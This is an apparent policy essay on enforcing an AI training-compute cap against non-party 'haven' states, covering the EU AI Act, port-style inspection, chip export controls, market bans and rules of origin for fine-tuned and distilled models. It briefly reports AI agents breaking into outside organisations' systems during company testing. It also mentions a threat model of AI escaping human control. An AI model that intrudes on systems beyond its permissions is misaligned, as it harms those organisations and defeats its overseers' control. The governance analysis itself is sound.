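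Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. It must resign, and tell the Commission's AI Office, if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. Annex XI already requires the documentation to state the training time, the provenance of the data and the computation used in training, which is the figure a compute cap would depend on.

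The Act attaches different consequences to that figure, though. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). A developer that met these duties could still sell a model in the EU after training it at a hundred times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Below the threshold, the developer of a free and open-source model normally needs no EU representative, even if training used several times the compute that the draft cap allows.

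The Act's enforcement powers look more like those of a port. When a developer's documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, much as a port would inspect a ship more closely. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the European Commission can make the developer turn off logging that would track their work. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order a model kept off the market after only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

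A port can physically hold a ship, but these powers are directed at the developer. A developer that ignores them risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fine is a serious threat mainly to companies with offices or bank accounts in Europe.

The Commission has held these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It announced a team of 38 to use them (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have their documents ready and a representative in place. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could "restrict,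 withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, regards this as the first time the Commission had mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

During the summer, AI agents from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing by the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both. However, Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. Lawyers argue that this puts the companies' internal testing beyond the Act's reach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption matters for a compute cap because, even if the lawyers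 are wrong about the incidents, a training run in a haven is development before a model goes on the market. The Act would not apply to the run, and its duties would start only when the developer brought the model to Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, much as port inspection exempts warships.

### How a model differs from a ship

A ship has to dock to unload, and the port controls it while it is there. But a haven-trained model can serve customers remotely, and detaining one copy of an open-weight model leaves all the others in use. The analogy works best for a model that a cloud company hosts inside a party state, because inspectors can examine the copy that customers use.

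Remote access also makes inspection less reliable. A port officer examines the same ship that later sails, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers could submit one version for testing and sell another. A domestic host could check the weights it runs against a digital fingerprint of the approved file. For a model hosted in the haven, the parties would need the developer's cooperation, and perhaps repeated checks through the service customers use.

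A bigger difficulty is that a model trained in breach of the compute cap may have no defect for inspectors to find. A port inspector can see a corroded hull and test a lifeboat. Evaluators can likewise test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen or can break into a computer network, but they can't tell from its behaviour alone how many operations were used to train it.

Even with access to the weights, inspectors still could not be sure whether a model's training had stayed under the draft treaty's compute cap. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware and the other from the number of parameters, which are essentially the weights. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with a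 hundred billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the cap. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nine times the cap, but the file would be the same size. The model trained on more tokens would probably be better, but a skilled developer with good data might get a similar improvement without exceeding the cap.

The remedy is different too. The owner of a detained ship can repair it and sail, but a developer cannot undo a training run that broke the cap, even by retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests. To enforce the cap, inspectors have to exclude such a model permanently, however safe it appears. Admitting it would give the haven's developer more favourable treatment than the parties' own developers, who may not train such a model. Read this way, the shipping principle supports making compliance with the cap a condition of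 entry, alongside the safety tests.

### Missing records as grounds for refusal

Supporters of inspection have a good reply to the problem of breaches that inspectors can't see. The parties can require the developer to show that there was no breach, and refuse the model if it can't, so they don't have to find the breach themselves. In the previous example, the decision would depend on the developer's evidence about the 1.5 trillion tokens, and a developer that kept no records would be turned away.

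Port inspectors already check records of conduct they cannot observe. They cannot see how much carbon dioxide a ship emitted over the past year, but under the 2025 procedures a ship can be detained if it lacks the required statement of its carbon intensity, a measure of its emissions relative to the transport work it does. Oil dumping is an even closer parallel, because it is a past act that may have happened far outside the port state's waters. American prosecutors have repeatedly charged shipping companies with bringing false oil record books into American ports, even where the crew had dumped the oil on the high seas. A party to a compute agreement could similarly punish a developer for filing a false training record on its territory, even though the training was legal in the haven where it took place.

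The AI Act provides some basis for the same approach. Friedl (2025) reads it as requiring authorities to restrict or prohibit a model if its foreign developer fails to appoint a representative and does not correct the failure. That reading is probably too strong for general-purpose models, because under Article 93 the Commission only "may request" such measures where they are necessary and appropriate. But the Commission can request them over missing documents, without first showing that the model is dangerous.

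Some developers would struggle to meet a strict rule on records. Developers of older models may never have kept the necessary logs, and a university group might have trained a small model on borrowed machines with little paperwork. The treatment of ships from non-parties suggests a fairer rule, in which inspectors accept other evidence and ask for less of it when a model is plainly too small to have come near the cap. Accepting only a certificate from a party to the agreement would bring back the ban by country. Allowing other evidence would also make the rule easier to defend under trade law.

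Forgery is the more serious problem. In 2026, the governments in the Paris agreement reported that a growing number of ships were operating with fraudulent registrations and certificates, according to Maritime Professional, and they are preparing guidance on handling them. A port officer who distrusts a certificate can contact the registry named on it, and can still examine the ship. An AI inspector with doubts about a training record from a haven might have nobody to ask except the developer and a government that profits from its data centres. A representative paid by the developer would have the same conflict of interest as a classification society paid by a shipowner.

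Unless the parties can independently check training records, a developer could evade the cap by forging its logs. The parties could instead refuse any large model whose training none of them had monitored. That policy would still admit small models from a haven, but for large ones it would have much the same effect as banning all models from that country.

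## The case against relying on market bans

Certification and port-style inspection apply to models that already exist. Some critics think governments should act earlier, by controlling chips, because the danger already exists by the time a model goes on sale. Others want to keep the market open to foreign models because they think a ban would leave users much worse off and could make AI harder to oversee.

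### Why a sales ban may come too late

Scher and colleagues mainly fear an AI that escapes human control, perhaps after speeding up AI research itself. Either could happen without any customers. A company in a haven could finish a training run and use the model to design its successor before selling anything. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their agents, not during customer use.

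Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting makes AI harder to control. While no dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on controlling training, which at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments also have to control its use, which requires more invasive measures. A sales ban would not control use by the developer or the haven's government.

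### The chip article in the draft treaty

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This treaty would set the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under Article VI, a new international agency would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, but the agency would refuse sales to non-parties unless there were a strong reason to allow them (a "presumption of denial").

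The rules for chip-making equipment are tighter, and even a party to the treaty could not count on approval to buy it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains in its notes to the article that chips usually last only a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built chip factories and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

The drafters think this is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. So a chip agency could start with a handful of suppliers, far fewer than the hosts and download sites that can distribute a model.

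Companies in a non-party could still rent chips in a party's data centres, where the agency would check that nobody trained above the cap. A stricter option in the notes would bar non-parties from renting chips or using models through APIs. This would be a market ban in the other direction, keeping the parties' models out of the haven and making them harder for its developers to distil.

The drafters hope access to chips would persuade states to join. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre similarly proposes export controls for countries outside the agreement and technical support for those inside it.

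Neither draft rules out economic pressure. Except in emergencies, Article XII of the book's treaty calls for parties to try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans before taking "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by cyberattack. A ban on the haven's models could be one of these measures, but the drafters would not depend on it to uphold the cap.

### The American rule on chips in foreign data centres

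The United States already uses its control over chips to regulate data centres abroad. American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or parent in the United States.

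Under the rule, a data centre that buys chips to serve European companies still needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for substantial computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, across one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, that many would reach the draft treaty's cap in about two weeks, so a rule meant to enforce the cap would need a much lower threshold.

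It would also have to apply to every company, because the American rule, like a ban on Chinese models, would miss an American developer that trained above the cap in a haven. A compute agreement could borrow the rule's method, which reaches data centres in other countries through the supplier, without the host government's consent. It is too early to know how well data centres will comply.

The rule also goes beyond chip controls. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions among the possible consequences. A government that prefers to control chips may therefore still need to threaten to restrict access to its market. In the same rule, the department removed the export-control category for model weights, which the previous administration had created in January 2025 and nobody had enforced.

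### Smuggled chips and existing clusters

Supporters of market bans can reply that chips get past export controls too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s. If all of them reached one data centre, they could exceed the draft treaty's cap in under three days.

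Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, but in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the department had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. So governments can be as reluctant to enforce chip controls as they are to enforce trade bans, and they can also relax the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy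 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

Even an export ban that nobody evaded would leave a haven with its existing chips. American guidance in May 2026 did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). The stricter November rule gives data centres that already serve the restricted companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", but an operator with enough chips for its next few training runs might accept that risk.

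The book's draft treaty would require each party to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, inspected facilities within 120 days, but non-parties would have no such duty. Scher and colleagues themselves stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A non-party that owned 10,000 H100s when the treaty took effect could train a model at ten times the compute cap every two weeks until the chips wore out. If training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of that size two years later would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today.

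Scher and colleagues propose that the parties respond to such a haven first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then, if necessary, disrupt its work by other means. Closing the parties' markets to its models would be among the mildest of these responses. The case for controlling chips first is therefore convincing for countries with few chips, but it gives the parties little reason to keep buying models from a haven that already has many.

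### What a ban would cost users

Opponents of market bans can point to how much companies already rely on cheap foreign models. The best-known figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies. CNBC figures reproduced by Human Progress show that Chinese models processed 4.5% of the tokens US companies used on the platform in the first half of 2025. The share has been above 30% every week since 8 February 2026 and had reached a record 58% by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026).

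These figures cover only US companies' use of OpenRouter, so they exclude models bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and downloaded models that companies run on their own machines. They probably overstate the Chinese share of all American business use, because a company that is happy with one American supplier has little need for a platform that offers dozens. More recent figures, which cover users worldwide, show that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

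A model's share of tokens can also differ from its share of spending. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* says Chinese open-source models cost 60% to 90% less than leading American ones. If the remaining 42% of tokens in July went to models at those American prices, the Chinese models received only about 12% to 36% of the money.

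The savings for an individual company can still be large. Lindy, a startup that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, says the switch saves it millions of dollars. At OpenRouter's prices, a company forced to switch back would pay 2.5 to 10 times as much per token.

A compute agreement need not cause that much disruption. The models in question come from Chinese developers, wherever they were trained, and many could stay legal because they predate the treaty or fall below the cap. Companies would mostly lose access to later, larger models, and that loss would grow as developers in the haven improved. Certification by country would also block their access to small, cheap models.

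### Whether a ban would reduce oversight

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative makes their use less visible. A company that loses access to a model on a well-known cloud host may run a private copy or use an obscure foreign provider, and both are harder for outsiders to audit. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

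The survey shows that people ignore workplace bans on AI, but it gives little evidence of how many would break a national law, or how much they would use a banned model if they did. A hospital that buys software through formal contracts has more to lose than an employee who opens a chatbot in another browser tab. A ban could greatly reduce total use even if some use continued in secret.

Published weights also let independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission. If the forty parties banned possession of a haven's weights, their safety researchers could not legally examine the models that worried them most. An exemption for research would solve most of that problem, but the parties would then have to stop companies from passing off ordinary products as research.

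Market bans would burden some countries more than others. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. In other countries, a free model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only alternative to sending data abroad. A party without its own AI industry would lose that option and depend more on a few foreign cloud companies, so it might want cheap access to permitted models in return for joining.

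Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building checks into chips, so that weights could circulate while authorities monitored the hardware that trains and runs them. Gomes is therefore close to supporters of chip controls on where to intervene, but not on whether to deny countries the chips. Gomes acknowledges that the proposal would not help much with older chips that lack such checks.

### Protectionism and payment for haven training

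A ban justified on safety grounds can also protect domestic companies from competition. China's commerce ministry made this kind of objection in October 2026, after the US government told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, reports that the ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" if the order substantively harmed China's interests.

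The ministry has an obvious interest in Chinese companies' sales, but the objection is still serious for a compute agreement. American developers would gain customers if DeepSeek left the market, whether or not its models were dangerous, so they would have reason to lobby for a broad ban. The parties could most easily answer the charge of discrimination by applying the cap to every model, with no exemptions for favoured companies.

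Leaving the market open would also do harm, because subscriptions from party states would help fund a haven's next training run over the compute cap and take business from local developers that stayed under the cap.

The haven earns less when its developers publish their weights. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users of Chinese open models pay hosting companies such as Featherless, partly to keep their data in the United States. These users pay the host for each token, and the developer may get nothing. The parties could therefore ban paid access to the haven's servers and tolerate the use of published weights. This would cut off much of the haven's income and leave researchers and small firms with models they could use. Companies could still build products on those weights. Fortune (2026) reports that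 the American startup Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2.

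## Which models would count as made in a non-party country

A ban on models from non-parties needs an origin test, a rule that decides which country a model counts as coming from. Without one, if a company in a party state built a product on a haven-trained model, as Cursor did with Kimi, lawyers could argue that the result was domestic, foreign or a mixture. The parties could borrow the methods customs officers already use for goods such as shirts and steel, but some of those methods would allow in almost any haven-trained model after a little extra work.

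### How customs law assigns origin

A product's origin can determine its tariff, or whether it may enter at all. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Rules of Origin*, goods "wholly obtained" in one country, such as mined ore or harvested wheat, come from that country. If several countries took part, the product comes from the one that carried out the "last substantial transformation". Suppose a Portuguese factory sews shirts from cloth that an Indian mill wove from Egyptian cotton. The shirts are Portuguese if sewing counts as substantial, and Indian if it doesn't but weaving does.

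All governments recognise substantial transformation, but they test for it differently, according to *Rules of Origin* (2016), a set of teaching materials on trade law. Some ask whether the work moved the product to a new heading in the tariff schedule, the numbered list that customs officers use to classify goods. Milling wheat into flour does this, because the two have different headings. Others ask what share of the product's value the work added. A government can also name a process, such as weaving, and assign the product to the country where that process took place.

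WTO members planned to replace these national rules with a common set within three years of starting work. In October 2008, more than 13 years after their agreement took effect, the WTO's *Harmonized Rules of Origin* was still a draft, and the responsible committee had not yet adopted or endorsed much of it. Parties to a compute agreement would benefit from writing their origin test into the treaty. Otherwise cloud companies could host a model in the party with the loosest test, and that test would in effect apply to everyone.

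### What the customs tests would make of a model

The WTO agreement covers only goods, and lawyers disagree about whether a model is one, so the parties would be using its rules only as a guide. They could rarely treat a model as wholly obtained in one country, because the chips probably came from Taiwan and the training text from websites all over the world. The draft harmonised rules sensibly disregard the origin of power, machinery and anything else that helps to make a product but does not remain in it, so a model trained on Taiwanese chips in a haven would not count as Taiwanese.

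Most cases would therefore depend on where the model was last substantially transformed. A developer in a non-party country could exploit this by doing the expensive training at home, sending the weights to a subsidiary in a party state, and having the subsidiary fine-tune them for a week. If fine-tuning counted as a substantial transformation, the finished model would count as made in the party state.

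The tariff-heading test would not help much. Customs schedules classify physical goods, so a downloaded model has no heading. Even if it had one, fine-tuning would only produce another model under the same heading. The test would give a clear but poor answer for the clinic's dictation device. A factory that assembled the device from a microphone, a processor and a case would probably move those parts to a new heading, so the device would count as made in the factory's country whatever model it contained.

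Tests based on value depend too much on price. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its contracts pays nothing for the weights and perhaps a few thousand dollars for computing and staff time, so by its own accounts it added all the value. Yet it added only about 0.0015% to the computation if the original run took 10²⁵ FLOP.

A test based on a named process would work better. The definition of a haven-trained model as one whose main training run took place in a haven already uses such a test, but the parties would have to define "main". The WTO agreement requires a government that uses this test to specify the operation precisely. The parties could specify the run that used the most computation, and include any run that produced the developer's starting weights in the comparison. The subsidiary's week of fine-tuning would then not change where the model counts as made.

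Customs law has two other features worth copying. First, WTO members planned to agree on a list of "minimal operations", such as packing and labelling, that can never confer origin by themselves. For models, the list might include compressing the weights to run on cheaper machines, changing the file format, or adding a company's name and tone of voice. Second, customs rules must apply regardless of the manufacturer's affiliation, so shirts made in an American-owned factory in Vietnam count as Vietnamese. A compute agreement needs the same principle.

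Under the WTO Agreement on Rules of Origin, an exporter can ask a government to rule on a product's origin in advance, and the government has up to 150 days to answer. AI models would need a faster procedure. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. A ruling also stays valid for three years only if the facts remain comparable, and they would not if the developer of a hosted model retrained it every month.

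### How much haven content to allow

US export licensing rules apply to a foreign-made product if it contains too much controlled American content, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for the product's destination. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets the usual limit at 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few countries under the tightest restrictions. If controlled American chips make up 20% of the price of a German machine, its maker can generally sell it to Brazil without an American licence but not to Iran. For some sensitive items, including certain encryption technology, any amount of American content is enough for the rules to apply.

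The parties could adopt a similar limit and admit a product if less than, say, 25% of its content came from a haven. This would spare companies that used a haven's model for some minor component. But the American calculation uses market prices, normally what the manufacturer paid, so the law firm's free weights would be valued at zero. If no market price is available, the rules allow other reliable methods, including production costs, and the same weights might then account for nearly all the content. Measuring computation, which is what the agreement limits, would avoid the argument over how to value the weights.

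Under the American rules, technology and source code that were used to design or produce a foreign product but are not part of it do not count towards the 25%. Separate "foreign direct product" rules cover some of those cases. They require American permission for certain foreign goods that were produced using specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was itself a product of such technology, even if the finished goods contain nothing American.

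A content limit alone would not cover models distilled from a haven's model. A student model contains none of its teacher's weights, so the teacher would resemble the design software that the American calculation leaves out. A direct-product rule could cover the student, but the parties would then have to decide how much use of a haven's model triggers the rule. A developer might use one to write a million worked solutions, or only to remove duplicate pages from its training text.

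American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Copying this exemption into a compute agreement would be a serious mistake, because it would let in every open-weight model from a haven unless the model's licence restricted copying.

### Products made with a banned input but not containing it

The parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals such as CFCs, faced a problem very like distillation. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance covers these chemicals on their own or in a mixture, such as refrigerant in a drum, but generally not inside a manufactured product such as a fridge. The parties therefore needed further provisions to stop non-parties from selling them the same chemicals in finished goods.

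Article 4 bans imports of the substances from non-parties and provides for a ban on listed products that contain them. Under its fourth paragraph, the parties are also to determine whether they could ban or restrict products made with the substances but not containing them. The standard example is circuit boards, which manufacturers cleaned with a CFC solvent that then evaporated.

In November 1993, the parties decided that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and that the treaty's technical panel should review the question regularly (*Decision V/17*, UN Environment Programme). The decision does not explain why, but a ban would have been hard to enforce because a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used, and a country imports an enormous number of them.

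A fine-tuned copy of a model from a non-party country resembles a fridge that contains CFCs, since the original weights are still there in altered form. A student model trained on the original model's outputs resembles a circuit board that was made using CFCs but contains none. So does a car whose engineers used a non-party model to write its braking software. The broader import standard proposed by Trager and colleagues would exclude the car, but it depends on the kind of ban that the ozone treaty's parties decided they could not operate.

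The agreement restricts computation, so every model trained above the compute cap is, strictly speaking, a product made with something controlled but not containing it. The parties can instead write the law to treat the weights as the controlled item, but they still have to establish how the developer produced them.

Few companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors could investigate each of them, whereas customs officers could never have investigated every supplier of circuit boards. The 1993 decision is therefore weak evidence against a ban on large haven-trained models, but stronger evidence against extending the ban to every small student model and every product designed with a haven's help.

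### Making the seller prove where a model came from

An origin test also needs a rule for cases where the facts are uncertain. The United States adopted a strict one for goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where it accuses the authorities of subjecting Uyghurs and other minorities to forced labour. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, customs officers must presume that forced labour went into any goods made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. They bar the goods unless the importer overcomes that presumption.

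The importer can do so in two ways. It can trace the supply chain and show that nothing in the shipment came from Xinjiang or a listed company. If something did, the importer must answer all the government's questions, follow official guidance on checking suppliers, and show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in American law, that no forced labour was involved. The act sets no minimum share, so a cotton shirt sewn in Vietnam can fall under it because of a little Xinjiang cotton in the thread.

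Parties to a compute agreement could presume that any model made wholly or partly in a haven had exceeded the cap. The seller could rebut this by showing that every training run took place in a party state, or that the runs in the haven stayed below the cap. The exact percentage of the model made in the haven would then not matter, and the burden of proof would fall on the company most likely to have the records.

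That last advantage disappears when someone else fine-tunes the model. The law firm has its own records, but it knows only what the haven's developer has published about the original run, and it cannot make that developer open its logs. A shirt importer can at least threaten to change suppliers. If the developer stayed silent, the law firm would lose its model even if the original run had complied with the cap. As with port-style inspection, the parties could set lighter requirements for models too small to have come near the cap.

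Even with a presumption, the parties would still have to define "in part", including whether a student model is partly made in the country where its teacher model was trained. Officials would also first need some reason to connect a product with a haven. That might require them to recognise that the product was derived from a model trained there, even though its maker had concealed this.

### The EU's one-third criterion

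The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, among other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), those duties usually extend to a company that modifies another company's model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects a change that large to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly.

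If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. If a developer in a haven kept its training figures secret, some of its European customers would therefore face a much lower limit.

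The criterion allocates duties and does not determine origin, so it is not a ready-made definition of substantial transformation. A company that meets it becomes responsible for documenting its own changes and data, while the original developer remains responsible for the original model. A customs rule is more drastic because it treats only the last country to substantially transform a product as its origin.

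The criterion still appears to be in force. The European Commission does not seem to have replaced its July 2025 guidelines, although it says in them that its approach may change as technology does. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking because few modifications meet it yet.

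The Commission uses computation as a proxy for whether a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, discuss measuring the change directly by comparing the abilities of the original and modified versions, or their answers to the same questions. This could be a better way to assign duties under the AI Act, but it would be easy to exploit as a test of origin. A week of fine-tuning can change how a model answers nearly everything, even though almost all its abilities still come from its training in the haven.

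### A worked case

Suppose the parties have set their cap at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, higher than the draft treaty's, and a developer in a haven trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵. A company in a party state then obtains the weights and fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The haven accounts for about 95% of the model's total of 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the fine-tuning used only a twentieth as much compute as the original run, the European criterion would not give the company a provider's duties.

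A second company trains the same base model much further, using 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 40% of the computation in the original run, so the company becomes a provider under the European one-third criterion. Yet 71% of the model's total computation was done in the haven. If the parties had adopted that criterion as their origin test, the model would count as domestic, and the company could sell a product built with 2.8 times the computation it was allowed to use itself.

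To bring the haven's share below 25%, a company would have to add more than 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the original run. That is six times the cap, so no company in a party state could lawfully do it in one run. A single lawful run could not even reduce the haven's share to half, because the original run exceeded the cap and the added run must stay within it. This holds for any cap, which is a good argument for measuring origin by computation. However, several companies could get around the limit by taking turns, each adding a lawful run to the last one's weights, unless the cap applied to the running total.

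The Commission's guidelines already provide a way to calculate that total. When a developer starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, the computation that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. By that method, both companies' models exceed the cap, and the parties could bar them without establishing where any of the computation took place.

With distillation, the haven's share depends on whether the base model's own training compute counts. Suppose a third company runs the base model on a cloud in the party state to generate a large body of text, using 2 × 10²³ FLOP. It then trains a new student model on that text with 10²⁵ FLOP, also in the party state. If only these two steps count, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the haven's share is zero. If the base model's training counts as well, the total rises to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the haven's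 share is about 85%.

| What the company in the party state does | FLOP it adds | Haven's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the base model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 95% |
| Trains the base model much further | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 71% |
| Adds the largest run the cap allows | 3 × 10²⁵ | 67% |
| Adds three times the original run | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 25% |
| Trains a student, ignoring the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 0% |
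| Trains a student, counting the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 85% |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate non-public training text, including text it later discarded, but not the computation used to train the teacher model that wrote it. If the company published the text, it would not have to count even the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate it, since nobody can reliably tell published synthetic text from other public text. These rules are reasonable for deciding which models need closer supervision in Europe, but in a compute agreement they would let a developer in a haven use legal student models to pass on much of what an illegal training run had achieved.

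If the parties counted all of the teacher's training, and a thousand companies each trained a student on text the teacher had generated, every student would be assigned the full 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even one that had learned from a few hundred pages. The parties could instead divide the teacher's training among its uses, as an accountant spreads the cost of a machine over everything it makes. If the teacher eventually used as much computation answering questions as it had used in training, this student would be assigned another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the haven's share would be about 2%. But that figure would be a poor measure of how much the student had learned, and the parties could not calculate it until the teacher was no longer in use.

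The parties could bar companies on their territory from training large models on the output of any model above the cap. This would be simpler than measuring what percentage of a model's training text came from such output, but a company that broke the rule would have an incentive to claim the text as its own.

### DeepSeek's distilled Llama models

DeepSeek's January 2025 release already raises most of these difficulties. The company released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, along with several smaller models trained to do the same. It made two of the smaller models by fine-tuning Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

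The larger model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from one of Meta's, has 70 billion weights. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and it trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05% as much. If Meta trained in the United States and DeepSeek in China, the model is almost entirely American by share of computation.

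DeepSeek's fine-tuned model could count as Chinese under a last-transformation test, because the fine-tuning came last and gave the model a new way of working through problems. It probably would not under the European criterion, because the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A restriction based on the developer's nationality, such as the federal order to remove DeepSeek's products, would treat the model as Chinese regardless of either test.

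Counting the teacher changes the result again. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Including that computation makes the larger model about a third Chinese. The smaller model has only 8 billion weights, so Meta used much less computation to train its base, and by the same formula, counting the teacher raises the Chinese share from almost nothing to about 80%. The two models share a developer, a teacher and the same kind of American base, but if each were assigned to the country with most of the computation, one would be American and the other Chinese.

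If the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP had applied to all this training, Meta's training run in the United States would have put the larger model over the limit before DeepSeek started working on it.

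## How a model's training history could be proved

The shares in these examples depend on how much computation each developer used, and officials often have only the developer's word for that. A developer can offer better evidence by letting inspectors repeat parts of the training, or by training in a data centre that inspectors monitor. Researchers have made real progress on both methods since 2023, but nearly all of the techniques they have developed require the developer's cooperation.

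### What developers declare

Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fill in a *Model Documentation Form*. It has fields for the model's size, the amount of training data, the number of chip-days, the energy used and the total FLOP. The AI Office sees the answers only if it requests them. Developers must name a general-purpose model they started from only if it was already on the market, so they could omit a base model that a developer in a haven never released. The form also has no field for where the model was trained, which a compute agreement would need.

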